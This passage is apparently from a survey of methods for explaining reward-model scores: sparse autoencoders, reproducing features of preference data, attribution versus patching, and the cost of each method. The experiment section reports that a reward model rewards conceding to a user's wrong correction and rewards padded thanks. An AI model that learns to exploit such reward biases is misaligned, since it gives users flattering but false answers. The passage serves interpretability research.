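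A ranking from reward bins would probably miss this. Language models rarely say "what the hell" to a user, so a sample of ordinary responses would contain too few instances to rank the phrase. Any that did occur would tend to be in casual exchanges or quotations, and the phrase's rank would reflect those contexts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Rewrites show how the score reacts to a change in the text. Opening up the reward model shows what happens between the text and the score. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, perhaps 4,000 of them, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a much larger set of patterns, using only a few of them at a time:

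$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. On any given token, $f_i$ is zero for most features. Because so few are active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognizable, such as a name or a kind of phrase. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then set $f_i$ to zero, run the rest of the model and see how the reward changes.

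In a small experiment, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a reward model that had about seven billion parameters and was trained on the Anthropic preference data. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. Testing every feature would have taken too long, so the researchers used an approximation to pick the 300 most promising and removed those one at a time. They looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the widest gap in reward, which resembles keeping the high and low bins and dropping the medium one.

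In one pair, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of the response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other response's reward unchanged. The researchers then wrote short test conversations. As an answer to a question about the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a joke about the user's mother. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, even though no one had said thanks earlier in the conversation. When a user wrongly disputed a correct answer, the reward model gave a higher score to an apology that said the user was right than to a reply that kept to the correct answer.

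These features explained only part of the differences in reward, and the experiment gave no overall percentage. Removing two features closed most of the gap in reward between a repeated answer and a fresh one, but for web addresses, removing the five strongest features didn't close the gap. Removing four features returned an answer padded with thanks to its original score in only some cases. Removing three lowered the reward for giving in to the user, but giving in still scored higher than not giving in.

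Readers of the results disagreed about what the features meant. One objected that penalizing every web address is a crude rule, since a language model can recall many useful ones. Another counted strings in the preference data and found that the data supports the rule, though many pairs go against it. That reader suspected the reward model might judge ordinary responses more subtly than the test sentences. One of the researchers agreed that this was likely for the padded thanks, which assistants in the training data probably never wrote.

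Both readers could be right. Raters may have had good reason to reject web addresses if the language model had invented them, and the reward model could have learned to reject addresses without learning to tell real ones from invented ones. A researcher could test this by taking real responses that people preferred even though they contained an address, deleting the address and scoring the responses again.

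A third question was whether the autoencoders had found anything that a person couldn't find by reading high- and low-scoring responses, guessing at a pattern, and editing a response to test the guess. The researchers hadn't made that comparison. Ranking words in reward bins is a systematic way to do the reading step, so a useful check would be to see which of the autoencoders' features a word list would also have shown.

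| Feature | Effect on reward | Would a word list show it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | lowers it | Probably, if the analyst counts phrases |
| Parts of a web address | lowers it | "https" yes, but the slashes and dots disappear with the punctuation |
| Repetition of an earlier answer | lowers it | No, because the repeated words differ each time |
| "No problem!" after thanks | raises it | Only partly, because "problem" has many other uses |
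| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | raises it | Only if users object to answers in the sample |

The word list works best when a feature is essentially a fixed phrase, as much of what the experiment found was. It fails on repetition because repetition is a relation between two parts of a conversation. The autoencoder also has an advantage in testing, because it shows which other features a hand-made edit has changed. In one test conversation, for instance, sentences that ended with punctuation scored higher than those that didn't, which an analyst deleting words could easily overlook.

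### Features that another team could not reproduce

Autoencoders can also describe preference data without using a reward model's internals. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, Movva and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2025) turned each response into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the chosen one's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Each feature it learned is a way two responses can differ, such as in formality.

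The embedding model has no connection to a reward model, so the features describe text, as TF-IDF weights do, and an analyst has to relate them to the scores separately. The features have an advantage over a word list because a feature can represent something no single word expresses.

Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method for their study of what reward models memorize, but embedded the responses with the language model from which they had trained their reward models. They allowed 32 features, with about four active for each pair. GPT-5 wrote a description of each feature from pairs that activated it strongly. A smaller model then judged 300 other pairs by that description, and the researchers kept the description only if the judgments correlated with the feature.

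They had difficulty reproducing the features Movva and colleagues reported, whichever embedding model or settings they tried. Many of their features were correlated and had nearly identical descriptions, and training a separate autoencoder on each part of the data made this worse. They got more useful results when they also trained the autoencoder to predict how well the reward models had learned or memorized each pair.

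Even then, the features overlapped. For one of the two datasets, the six descriptions with the strongest correlations all concerned whether a response used lists or plain paragraphs. For the other, 22 descriptions passed the check, but ten had correlations of 0.35 or less, so each explained at most about an eighth of the variation in its feature. "Does not directly answer the prompt", which sounds like an important finding, had a correlation of only 0.23.

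This suggests that a list of features depends heavily on the choices made in producing it, much as a word list depends on stopwords and smoothing. It doesn't prove the original features wrong, since the two teams used different embedding models by default and a reimplementation can contain small errors. With a word list, anyone who has the responses can recount "sorry" and get the same number. A feature's description also depends on two more language models, one to write it and one to check it.

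Some of the features would also have shown up in a word list, because a response in another language contains words that occur nowhere else, and a recipe contains "flour" and "oven". A word list would probably miss the preference for lists over paragraphs, just as it would miss a rule that counts paragraphs.

### Contributions and causes inside the model

An explanation from the model's internals can be exact and still fail to identify what the score depends on. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a software library for looking inside reward models and used it to test whether two ways of measuring importance agree. The first follows from the design of the model. The final layer computes the reward as

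$$r=w\cdot h+b$$

where $h$ is the last internal state and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. In a model with 32 layers, $h$ is the sum of the initial representation of the text and 64 further contributions, two from each layer. One comes from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the other from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Multiplying each contribution by $w$ divides the reward exactly among the 64 blocks. This is called attribution.

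The second measure, patching, replaces a block's output for one response with the same block's output for another response, runs the rest of the model and records how much the reward changes. Patching therefore changes the calculation, while attribution only breaks down a finished one.

By attribution, the last few feed-forward blocks were the most important. In both reward models that Nadaf studied, the very last one was among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each category tested. If patching agreed, ranking the 64 blocks by the size of their patching effects would give a similar order. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

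| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.45 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| ArmoRM | −0.28 | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

The two measures disagreed. For the helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, attribution ranked the last feed-forward block highest, with 5.6 points of reward, while patching ranked the first feed-forward block highest, with a change of 30.3 points. Nadaf explains that later blocks partly duplicate one another, so the model can do without any one of them, whereas all later blocks depend on the early ones. He recommends attribution for exploration, and patching for claims about causes.

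Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the table covers only three pairs per model. A large effect from patching the first block is unsurprising, because replacing its output for the entire text brings in a lot of information about the other response's words. In the Skywork model, the average gap in reward between two helpfulness responses was 6.4 points, so a change of 30 points from replacing one block's output suggests that the patch put the model into a state that no real text would produce. The library can flag such states, but the reported comparison doesn't show whether it flagged any patch.

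In another of Nadaf's tests, the two kinds of measure did agree. He derived directions in the model's internal state for six concepts, including confidence and hedging, and measured how closely each one aligned with $w$. He then added each direction to the internal state and recorded the change in reward. In the Skywork model, the change per unit added was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment for all six concepts. If the direction is added near the last layer, a nearly constant ratio is almost guaranteed, because the reward formula multiplies the internal state there by $w$. The intervention would then repeat the first measurement instead of testing it.

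The results are also hard to interpret because confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet adding the direction for either one raised the reward. The directions may share something that has little to do with either concept, such as being typical of a fluent answer. In a separate test with two pairs of responses, the same model scored the more confident wording lower. A label on an internal direction needs checking against real text, as does a theme that an analyst infers from a word list.

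None of Nadaf's measurements shows how much individual words contribute to the reward. His blocks are parts of the network, so knowing that the last feed-forward block contributes 5.6 points doesn't show whether "step" or "sorry" affected the score. The formula would also give each autoencoder feature's share of the reward, $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$, if the autoencoder is trained on the last layer. That would be closer to an explanation people can read, but Nadaf lists it as an experiment still to run.

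### Cost, access and strength of evidence

The methods differ most in what they require. The times in the table come from Nadaf and are for a reward model with eight billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor.

| Method | Access to the reward model | Main cost | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin rankings | Scores only | One score per response | A word goes with high or low scores in this sample |
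| LIME and SHAP | Scores only | Often hundreds of scores per response | Average effect of a word across mostly broken versions of one response |
| Rewrites by attribute | Scores only | 30 rewrites per pair, plus their scores | Effect of the whole rewrite |
| Attribution to blocks | Weights | About 10 seconds per pair | A block's share of the sum |
| Patching all blocks | Weights | About 30 minutes per pair | Effect of replacing a block's output |
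| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | 8 to 24 hours of training per layer | Effect of removing a feature, whose label may be wrong |

The bin rankings need 900 scores for the 900 responses in the running example. If the responses formed 450 pairs, rewriting them by attribute would take 13,500 language-model rewrites, each with a new score. Patching every pair would take 225 hours. In practice, researchers use these two methods on small selections of pairs, so the choice of pairs matters. The 2,000 pairs with the widest gaps may not resemble the rest of the data, and three pairs are too few to represent it.

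Companies that train language models seldom publish their reward models, so outsiders can't patch their activations or train autoencoders on them. Someone who can submit text and get a score back can still build word lists, compute LIME credits and test rewrites. Of these methods, rewrites give the strongest evidence about what causes a score, provided the edit is small and a control shows how much an irrelevant edit of the same size changes the score.

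A bin ranking also means such edits need much less scoring, because it narrows down which words to test. Deleting each of the top 20 words from 50 responses that contain it takes 1,000 new scores, about as many as the ranking itself. Features that aren't words, such as repetition or a false claim, have to come from another source, such as an autoencoder, a list of attributes or a person reading the responses.
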